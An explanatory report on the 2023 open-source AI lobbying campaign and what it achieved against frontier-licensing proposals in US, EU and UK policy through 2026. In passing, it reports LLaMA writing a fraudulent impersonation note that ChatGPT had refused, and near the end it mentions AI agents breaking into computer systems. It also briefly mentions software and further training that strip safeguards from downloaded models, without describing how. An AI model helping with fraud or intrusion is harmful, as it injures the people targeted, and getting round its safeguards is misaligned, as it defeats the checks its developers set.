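# What the 2023 open-source AI campaign achieved in US, EU and UK policy

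## What the campaign wanted and how its influence can be judged

The 2023 open-source AI campaign was a series of open letters, testimony, policy papers and lobbying by technology companies, non-profits and academics who wanted developers to stay free to publish advanced AI models. They had no common organisation or budget. They argued against requiring licences for developers of the most capable models, and against rules that would make it harder to put such models online for download.

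Much of the policy that followed matched what the campaigners wanted. The US Congress passed no licensing law, and President Biden ordered a study of openly published models rather than restricting them. The European Union exempted open-source models from some duties in its AI Act. The United Kingdom did not legislate. In 2024 the same dispute returned in California over a bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It is harder to establish how much of this the campaign caused, because many other people opposed the same measures for their own reasons.

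### Weights, licences and compute thresholds

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the model text or images, compares its output with the right answer and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) defines weights as the US government does, as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to inputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. They can also train it further on their own data, producing a derivative model that may have new abilities or may lack the original's safeguards.

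An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the weights of the models behind ChatGPT private and sells access to the models. "Open-source AI" is a narrower term for models whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share them. People disagree about how much else the developer must publish. Meta called its Llama 1 and 2 models open source but, as Aaronson points out, published their code, weights and user guides without a full description of the training data. Critics call this practice "open washing". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, proposed a definition for AI in 2024. By that December, only about 20 companies and 100 individuals had registered their support, according to OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024). The disagreement matters in law when a statute exempts "open source", because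 someone must then decide which models qualify.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies once other people have downloaded them. If a company finds that its closed model helps people do something dangerous, it can retrain the model, block the users or shut down the service.

This was the background to the proposals for frontier licensing, under which a company would need a government body's permission to build or release the most capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the idea to Congress in May 2023, calling for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said much the same soon afterwards. Others compared the scheme to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves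 medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe that kind of approval as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments the developer must carry out first. They doubt that a simple copy would suit frontier AI, partly because the product is hard to define.

Microsoft had run into the same difficulty. Its licensing blueprint, as reported in Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), was meant for a small number of very advanced models, and the company admitted that defining a highly capable model would be one of the first challenges. A compute threshold is one way round this. It is a legal trigger that depends on how much computation went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

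C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer can work this out before training starts, which is the attraction for a regulator. The open developers' complaint is that the figure is the same whatever people later do with the model, and that a line drawn above today's largest models will in time take in ordinary ones.

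Licensing burdens open release more than closed models. The agency Altman proposed would have had the power to revoke licences. A closed developer that loses its licence can shut down its servers, but an open developer can't withdraw copies that other people have already downloaded, so a regulator would have to refuse permission before the model is published. For the same reason, open developers would struggle to meet duties to monitor users or fix faults after launch, and they have no control over the derivative models that other people make. Volunteer groups are also less able than Microsoft to afford the cost of compliance.

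### Who campaigned

Meta had its own models to defend. Hugging Face runs the website where developers share models and datasets, and GitHub does the same for software. EleutherAI, which trains open models, and LAION, which assembles open training datasets, are non-profit research groups. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, and Creative Commons, which writes public licences for creative work, had taken part in earlier disputes over the open internet. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

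Academics supplied much of the argument. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton described licensing as a form of non-proliferation, like that used for nuclear weapons, and argued that it would benefit only the incumbents. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, argued similarly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail to make anyone safer and would concentrate power in a few hands.

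The campaigners wanted open release for different reasons, and some of them also wanted a fair amount of regulation. LAION's *Open letter to EU Parliament* appealed to Europe's digital security and strategic independence, and had the support of the research network ELLIS and a German association of more than 400 AI companies. Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, discussed how to protect privacy and what a proper liability regime would look like when he addressed senators in November 2023 (his written submission is Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*). Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, announced in 2023 that it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One policy expert interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition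 to any regulation of general-purpose AI. GitHub was in an unusual position because it belongs to Microsoft, whose president had endorsed licensing.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023 with 1,821 signatures, brought together the campaign's broadest coalition. The signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Catherine Stihler of Creative Commons, Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, as well as known critics of the industry such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. They conceded that open models carry risks and can be abused, but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" but did not say what kind that was,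 and the text does not contain the words "licence" or "threshold". They also acknowledged "divergent" views on how to manage and release open-source AI. Such a varied group could only agree on a vague text, which makes it hard to judge the statement's influence by comparing it with legislation.

### What they asked for

The campaigners' more specific writings come down to four demands, each of which one can check against a final text.

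| Demand | Met if | Refused if |
|---|---|---|
| No licence to build or release models | No developer needs official permission before training or release | A public body can forbid training or release in advance |
| No ban on publishing weights | Anyone may post weights, even if they must first test the model or notify someone | The law forbids publication, or allows it only to some |
| Lighter duties for open developers | The law names open models and frees them from duties that closed ones carry | Open and closed models carry the same duties, or open ones carry more |
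| Rules on uses rather than models | Duties fall on whoever uses AI for a given purpose | Duties follow from a model's size or capability alone |

Howard and the two Princeton authors pressed the first demand. LAION and GitHub pressed the third in papers to the EU's legislators. The fourth had backers well outside the open-source world. In three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, experts said that companies were pushing for regulation of individual uses instead of general-purpose systems. The second demand is the hardest to trace to a 2023 document. Its clearest wording came in March 2024, when Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of open models. That is a softer request than "no ban", and a government could meet it while still imposing some restrictions.

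A legislature that does nothing satisfies the first two demands and does not violate the fourth. Only the third requires a new clause in a law. This makes the European exemption much easier to investigate than inaction by Congress or the British Parliament, because a clause has a drafting history.

The main events of 2023 ran as follows.

- 28 April: LAION and its supporters write to the European Parliament about the draft AI Act, in LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023).
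- 2 May: the advocacy group Open Future takes up the letter. In Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), it notes that neither the Commission's proposal nor the member states' version had treated open-source AI as a separate category.
- May: Altman proposes a licensing agency to Congress.
- 10 July: Howard publishes his essay against licensing.
- 26 July: GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and others publish a joint paper on the AI Act. They ask for clearer definitions of AI components, among other changes, according to Akin Gump's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023).
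- September: the Senate opens its "AI Insight Forums", a series of meetings to inform members about AI. On the 21st LAION writes to the European Parliament again, in LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023).
- 25 October: the other side writes to congressional leaders. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) is a call for three policies, licensing among them.
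- 30 October: President Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- 31 October: Mozilla publishes the joint statement.
- 1–2 November: the British government holds its AI Safety Summit.
- 8 November: Surman addresses the Senate forum on privacy and liability.
- December: EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act.

### Why getting what one asked for does not prove influence

Political scientists have studied how to measure lobbying influence for decades, mostly in older industries. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) defines influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, so a match between the two is some evidence of influence but not proof. Influence is hard to trace because groups use several channels at once, including private meetings, public campaigns and election money. They also lobby against one another, so a group that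 seems to have lost may have prevented a worse outcome. And they can act at different stages, when officials set the agenda, make the decision or carry it out.

One of the methods Dür reviews is called preference attainment: the researcher compares each group's demands with the result. In its simplest form this is a tally of demands met and refused. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used a finer version on 15 legislative proposals of the European Commission, in which they measured how far a government had moved towards each group. Put P for the outcome the group wants, S for the government's starting position and F for its final one. The gain is then

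|P − S| − |P − F|

On a made-up scale, 0 means no duties on open models and 10 means a licence for every one of them. If the group wants 0 and a law moves from 6 in the first draft to 2 in its final form, the gain is 6 − 2 = 4. This measures movement in the group's direction but not what caused it, so the formula can credit the group with changes it didn't bring about. In the case of Congress, the formula can instead miss influence the campaign had. The United States had no licensing law before 2023 and none after, so the starting and final positions are both 0 and the gain is nil, although the campaign got everything it wanted. If a licensing bill would otherwise have passed, the campaign's influence was large, but the formula misses it because it has no term for a bill that never passed.

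In process tracing, the other main approach, the researcher follows a decision from the request through meetings and drafts to the vote, and looks for evidence at each step. This shows how influence worked, whereas preference attainment shows only that wishes and results agree. But much lobbying happens in private, and a researcher who finds no record of a meeting may wrongly conclude that nobody met. Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, and recommends combining them. A third method, asking participants who they think had influence, is the simplest but records only perceptions. Lobbyists exaggerate their influence to please their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them.

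### Four tests

The same four questions help to judge the campaign's influence on the results in Washington, Brussels, London and Sacramento. Did the campaign make its demand before the policy text appeared? Does the text use the campaign's specific wording or ideas? Do insiders credit the campaign? Would other causes have been enough to produce the result without it?

Some answers count for more than others. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by what passing or failing a test would show about a hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun" test does confirm the hypothesis, while failing only weakens it. A "straw in the wind" is weaker evidence that makes the hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. Collier treats these categories as a guide rather than as fixed classes, since the weight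 of a piece of evidence can depend on what one already knows.

Timing is a hoop test, which can rule out influence but cannot prove it. A demand that became public after officials had finished a text cannot have shaped that text, but many earlier demands also had no effect. Wording can come close to a smoking gun if the phrase is distinctive and the campaigners used it first. An unusual definition copied into law from a GitHub paper would be strong evidence, but praise for innovation in a preamble would not, because lobbies of all kinds praise innovation.

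Testimony is usually weak evidence of influence because, as Dür explains, lobbyists and officials can gain from the stories they tell. It is stronger when it goes against the speaker's interest, such as when a supporter of licensing says a clause was dropped because of the open-source lobby. It is stronger still when drafts or emails from the time support it.

The last question, about rival causes, most limits what one can claim for the campaign, because opposition to licensing in 2023 was wide and included objections that did not depend on a belief in open-source software. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a new AI "super-regulator" would duplicate or conflict with agencies that already had powers over AI. It favored audits and the reporting of harmful incidents. Adam Thierer, a free-market analyst, objected that enforcement would need "Orwellian" surveillance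 and doubted that China would follow the same rules, as reported in R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Criticism from Brookings was that licensing alone would not be enough.

Public opinion is easier to set aside as a rival explanation. Dür warns that a group can look powerful when it merely agrees with the public, but here the public leaned against open models. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov online poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The poll was conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, and few respondents can have thought about the matter before. Even so, it is hard to argue that voters pushed governments towards open models.

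Competing explanations are often compatible, as Sherry Zaks showed in work that Collier discusses in a 2019 addendum to his article. Congress may have failed to act both because it was divided and because lobbyists gave its members a respectable reason to wait. The fair question is then how much the campaign contributed, which rarely has a precise answer.

Mozilla's joint statement shows how the tests work in practice. Biden's executive order asked for a study of open weights and did not restrict anyone from publishing them, but he signed it on 30 October, the day before the statement came out. The statement therefore fails the timing test and cannot be credited with influencing the order, however similar their wording. The wider campaign may still have influenced it, since Howard and others had argued against licensing since the summer and some of the signatories may have spoken to the White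 House in private, but that claim needs its own evidence. The statement did come early enough to affect later events. The British summit opened the next day, though its preparations must have been nearly complete by then, and the study that the order set in motion was still under way in 2024, when Mozilla sent in its views.

The statement came early enough to influence the AI Act, because the EU's negotiators did not finish until December. But the signatories included Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's minister for digital affairs, whose government had a vote on the law. He must already have agreed with the statement when he signed it, so it cannot have persuaded him. Either the campaign had won him over earlier or he had his own reasons, perhaps to do with French companies such as Mistral. Only evidence from before October could show which.

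### What research finds about companies and AI policy

Academic work on corporate influence over AI rules is recent, and most of it concerns "regulatory capture". Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company can get the policy it wants without regulatory capture, as long as the policy doesn't go against the public interest.

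The campaigners often used the term themselves, accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of seeking licences to keep competitors out, the classic form of capture that the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Wei and colleagues question how sincere such accusations are when they come from companies with something to gain, and cite Andreessen Horowitz, LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive among their examples. Their own evidence gives the theory little support. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, excluding anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Companies' use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three. One of those experts said that building barriers to competitors was not yet a goal of AI companies, and another thought the idea made no sense when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts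 interviewed instead feared weak regulation or none.

When asked how companies exert influence, the experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, control of information in 9, and the status of technology executives and influence over the media in 7 each. Donations came up in only 4. One expert said companies argue against regulation by claiming that open source drives economic growth. Another, from a European think tank, described attempts to weaken the AI Act through a broad open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds. Even so, most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

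The interviews measure what Dür calls attributed influence, because they record what well-informed people believed. They took place within weeks of the events of 2023, so the experts were more likely to remember those events accurately, but only two of the experts were current or former congressional staff. The interviews are good evidence that open-source arguments reached policymakers, but they don't reliably show that those arguments changed a vote.

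Counts of lobbyists have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate companies that favoured licensing from those that fought it. Wei and colleagues cite figures, covering both groups, in which the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023 and industry had hired 85% of them. A group's financial resources are also limited evidence of its influence. Dür describes a study of 98 US policy issues in which they only weakly predicted whether a group got its way, and business did only slightly better than other lobbies.

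Birhane, Angius and colleagues published a larger survey of methods, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, in 2026. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or to get round existing law. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and news reports over-represent conflicts that journalists could see. Their work is useful as a catalogue of what to look for in a given case.

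The written record is fuller for the United States because federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through comments alone. The earlier studies it reviews disagree on whether comments change rules at all. Some found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, and others found at best a weak link between what commenters request and what the rules contain. One study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 is directly relevant to the wording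 test. It found that about two-thirds of the passages in which agencies cited a comment came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they go on to reject, partly to protect themselves in court, so a campaigner's name in an official document shows that somebody read the submission, but is not good evidence that it influenced the rule.

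## Why Congress passed no licensing law

Sam Altman proposed an agency to license AI models when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology on 16 May 2023. He suggested that the agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Several senators also wanted a new agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

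Nobody on the panel spoke for open developers. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises AI companies. Marcus mentioned open models as a danger, saying that an open-source language model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He asked for safety evaluations, similar to clinical trials, before companies release systems widely.

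### The LLaMA letter and the licensing framework

Three weeks later, on 6 June, the subcommittee's leaders wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models (US Senate, 2023). They were its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. In February Meta had let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights, and within days someone had put the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The senators asked what risks Meta had assessed beforehand, whether it had considered offering access through its own servers instead, and whether it had guidelines for keeping some models private. They also wrote that LLaMA had complied with a request for a simple fraud that ChatGPT had refused, a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and in need of money.

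Blumenthal and Hawley set out the case for openness fairly. They wrote that open access lets a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that concentrating AI in a few firms could stifle competition. But they thought that, at this stage of the technology, a company could better control abuse of a closed model, whereas an open one "will always be available to bad actors". Arguments much like the campaign's were in a Senate document by early June, before most of the campaign's American writings, and the senators who repeated them went on to propose licences. The same arguments in a later document therefore did not necessarily come from the campaign.

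Open-source experts called the letter a threat to their community, according to VentureBeat. Zuckerberg declined to comment, beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science.

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a US AI law. The text on the US Senate website would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and state attorneys general might have shared enforcement. The body's staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators meant to guard against capture.

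The framework has no separate rule for open models. It also has no compute threshold, so the new body or a later bill would have had to decide which models were sophisticated enough to need a licence. Meta would probably have needed one for its larger models. A university or a volunteer group could have argued that it was exempt because it was not a company. The senators did not say who would be responsible for a derivative model.

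The framework also included export controls, which could have hurt open developers more. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. People in any country can download weights from a public website, so a strict rule could have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

The framework did not lead to a bill in that Congress. Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cited news reports that one was coming. Witnesses at a September hearing, including one from the chip maker NVIDIA, called the framework a good start and said Congress should do more, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. A US bill normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the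 Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Blumenthal and Hawley never gave a committee anything to vote on, so there are no amendments or roll calls that might have shown the effects of lobbying.

### What open-source advocates told Congress

Two prominent open-source advocates testified in 2023, and neither attacked licensing in his written statement. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the House Science Committee on 22 June that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American values and interests, as VentureBeat reported. His written statement, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), is more cautious. He conceded that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, and argued that a fully closed one shuts out researchers and auditors. He wanted detailed documentation for every AI system, open or closed, and more money for the National Institute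 of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Licensing did come up at the same hearing, when CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified that the country might need a new organisation "to license AI software".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September, eleven days after the framework came out. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), he argued that an open model can become an industry standard, as the internet did, and that outsiders who test it will find flaws that its developer can then fix. He also argued that by sharing current tools, Americans would improve their models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. He accepted that not every model "can or should be open sourced" and welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements. He came closest to opposing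 licences when he expressed hope that American rules would offer an alternative to approaches meant to curtail American innovation, but this sounds more like a complaint about Europe.

Jeremy Howard and the Princeton authors argued against licensing much more bluntly, but in essays for the public. Their arguments may well have reached senators through staff or private meetings. In the formal record, the campaigners mostly explained why openness was good and left Congress to infer that licensing would harm openness.

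### Closed forums and a roadmap

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked through their subcommittee, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer set up a separate process. He thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums".

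The first forum took place on 13 September, five days after the licensing framework appeared. Each speaker had three minutes. A person in the room told Fortune (2023) that Zuckerberg raised the choice between closed and open-source models and that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. Most participants seemed to support some kind of independent assessment. When Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand, though they could do so without agreeing on much. In his prepared speech, Zuckerberg (2023) committed himself to very little by saying that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

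The Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* reported that the participants disagreed about open source. This disagreement may have been the campaigners' most useful contribution in Washington. Senators had heard the best-known AI company ask for licences in May, but by September they could no longer assume that the whole industry wanted licensing.

Schumer told reporters he meant to pass legislation within months. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an actual bill to debate. Hawley stayed away. When the eighth forum closed in December, Schumer said competition in the open-source community "could be a powerful tool" for improving safety and security controls if leading developers took a more modular approach (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). This was friendlier to open developers than anything in the licensing framework, although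 Blumenthal and Hawley had conceded the same point about safety in June.

Schumer and the other organisers, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap of recommendations to Senate committees (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). The four, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to reach at least $32 billion a year. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged that the roadmap had "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

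Two of the senators' recommendations bear on open models and licensing. One asked committees to study different ways of releasing AI systems and to "understand the differences between closed versus fully open-source models" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024). The other called for a method to decide when the government should require an evaluation before deployment. A committee could have followed both and proposed either a licence for open models or no rule at all.

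More than 150 experts had taken part in the forums, but most reactions to the roadmap were critical, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Krishna, who had opposed licensing at the first forum, was among those who praised the roadmap.

### Romney's narrower licence

A month before the roadmap, four senators (Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King) had revived the idea of licensing in a more limited form. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* covered only the risk of AI helping someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold also used in Biden's executive order. A developer would have had to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a licence before release. The senators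 left open whether this body would be a new agency, an existing department or a body made up of several agencies.

This threshold was far above the computation used to train the models that had worried Blumenthal and Hawley. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 1.4 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations for this model. It would have needed a licence only if its training had used roughly 180 times as much computation.

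Romney and his colleagues were also the first of these senators to provide for open release in a licensing scheme. They suggested several tiers of licence. A developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers. The scheme did not exempt open developers, who would have needed the most permissive licence to publish the weights of a covered model.

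In December 2024 the four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models. Unpassed bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and that Congress had about two weeks left. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, when Romney also left the Senate.

### Whether the campaign stopped it

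The campaigners spoke early enough to have influenced the Senate. Delangue testified in June 2023 and Howard published his essay in July, almost a year before the roadmap. But Blumenthal and Hawley released their licensing framework after both, and it made no concession to open developers. If the campaign had an effect, it was on other senators' willingness to take up the framework.

The documents contain little of the campaign's language. The roadmap's sentence on open and closed models is neutral, and anyone who attended the first forum could have written it. Schumer's closing remark comes closest to a campaign argument, but the idea that software is safer when many people can inspect it is decades old. Romney's tiers show that his group had considered open release, but they are contrary to what the campaigners wanted.

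Insiders' accounts don't help the campaign's case much either. According to Fortune's source, it was Krishna who objected to licensing at the first forum, while Zuckerberg talked about openness. Krishna wasn't entirely neutral on open source, since IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, that December. But IBM mainly sold AI to businesses and had its own reasons to dislike a new regulator. Wei and colleagues' interviews suggest that AI companies in general, which could include the campaigners' own, influenced the policy agenda, but they don't link that influence to the fate of licensing.

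Other explanations are stronger. One is that Congress passes little technology law on any subject. In their roadmap, the senators called for a federal privacy law, which Congress had debated for years without passing one. On the day of the first forum, Schumer described his talks on AI with the House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, as encouraging. Less than three weeks later the House removed McCarthy, and it did not choose a successor until 25 October.

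The other parts of the Blumenthal and Hawley framework offer a rough check on this explanation. If opposition to licences had been the main obstacle, the parts that open-source advocates could accept would probably have done better. The framework included duties to disclose a model's training data and limitations. Delangue had asked for more documentation, and LeCun had welcomed transparency requirements, but Congress did not enact a general disclosure duty either. It did pass a law on one of the specific harms the senators had named, which members could support without taking a position on model weights. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

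Committees also compete for control of new subjects. Blumenthal and Hawley led a Judiciary subcommittee, but the Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department and its AI safety researchers, so the two committees would probably have had to share any bill that created an AI regulator. Schumer avoided this problem by holding forums outside the committees, but faced it again when he sent them his recommendations. Direct evidence of such rivalry is more recent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays Semafor's reporting that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying that month against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

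The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI rules has a similar history. Companies want a single federal law, while many state politicians and safety groups oppose overriding the states. In comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all supported federal override, according to Just Security. By July 2026 legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, so the dispute mattered much more than in 2023. It helps explain the deadlock of 2025 and 2026, but it can't have done much to stop the framework, which came before the main state laws on frontier models.

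Competition with China worked against licensing throughout, although it does not always favour open models. Blumenthal and Hawley cited China as a reason to restrict the transfer of models, while LeCun cited foreign adversaries as a reason to share them. The argument weighed more clearly against licences, because any approval process takes time. Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing in the industry, had changed his position by May 2025, when he told senators that to keep winning the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). He had reason to worry about delay without the open-source campaign, since a licence could slow OpenAI down even though it keeps the weights of its leading models private.

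Voters did not demand that Congress leave AI models unlicensed. In the 2023 YouGov poll, twice as many respondents opposed open-sourcing powerful models as supported it. Aaronson notes that the pollsters first explained the difference between open and closed models, so respondents were not just reacting to an unfamiliar phrase.

Licensing would probably have failed in 2023 and 2024 even without the open-source campaign. The campaigners helped end the appearance of industry agreement, which made it easier for senators to wait. But there is no sign that Blumenthal and Hawley nearly had the votes for a licence and lost them over open weights.

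### The bills of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dropped their earlier proposal for an independent licensing body. The bill would still work partly like a licence, because developers of advanced systems could not lawfully deploy them without first taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Those who did not take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

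In 2026 other members of Congress proposed ways for the government to stop a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in June, and by November it had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. In September Reuters described a Senate draft that the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), they had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

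| Proposal | What officials could do | What it would mean for an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Penalise deployment by a developer that has not taken part in federal testing | Testing would have to come before publication |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, June 2026) | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | An order made after publication would not reach the copies already downloaded |
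| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026) | Block the release of certain models judged unsafe; companies could challenge the decision in federal court | A block would work only before publication; a duty to design against catastrophe might extend to altered copies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September 2026) | Pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists | Open and closed developers would both have to stop |
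| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, 2026) | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | The developer could not switch off a model running on other people's computers |

The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft only partly meet the campaign's first demand. A developer could release a model without asking permission, as the campaigners wanted, but an official could still forbid the release in advance. Under a licence, the developer must satisfy the government that the model is safe enough, whereas under these proposals the government must find the danger itself, and under the Senate draft it might have to defend its decision in court.

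The law firm Crowell & Moring describes no separate rule for open weights in any of the bills it surveys, but its short summary could leave out an exemption, and no one outside the negotiations can check the Senate draft. The AI Kill Switch Act would threaten open developers most, since it would require companies to keep a "technical capability" to shut their systems down. Democratic senator Mark Warner's proposal to ban software that bypasses AI safety controls could also affect them, depending on its wording, because people use such software to remove safeguards from downloaded models. The Senate draft may matter less to them at first because it would cover only the most advanced models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, and their leading models are closed.

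The return of these ideas fits the view that the earlier proposals failed mainly because few members of Congress thought them urgent. Open-source advocates were still active, yet politicians in both parties were now willing to let the government block a model. Since 2023, AI agents had broken into computer systems, and voters had come to care about AI. Crowell & Moring cite a 2026 exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

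None of these bills was law by the start of December 2026. The country still had no single comprehensive AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 provided only for voluntary vetting of frontier models. In the November elections Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills the old one has not passed.

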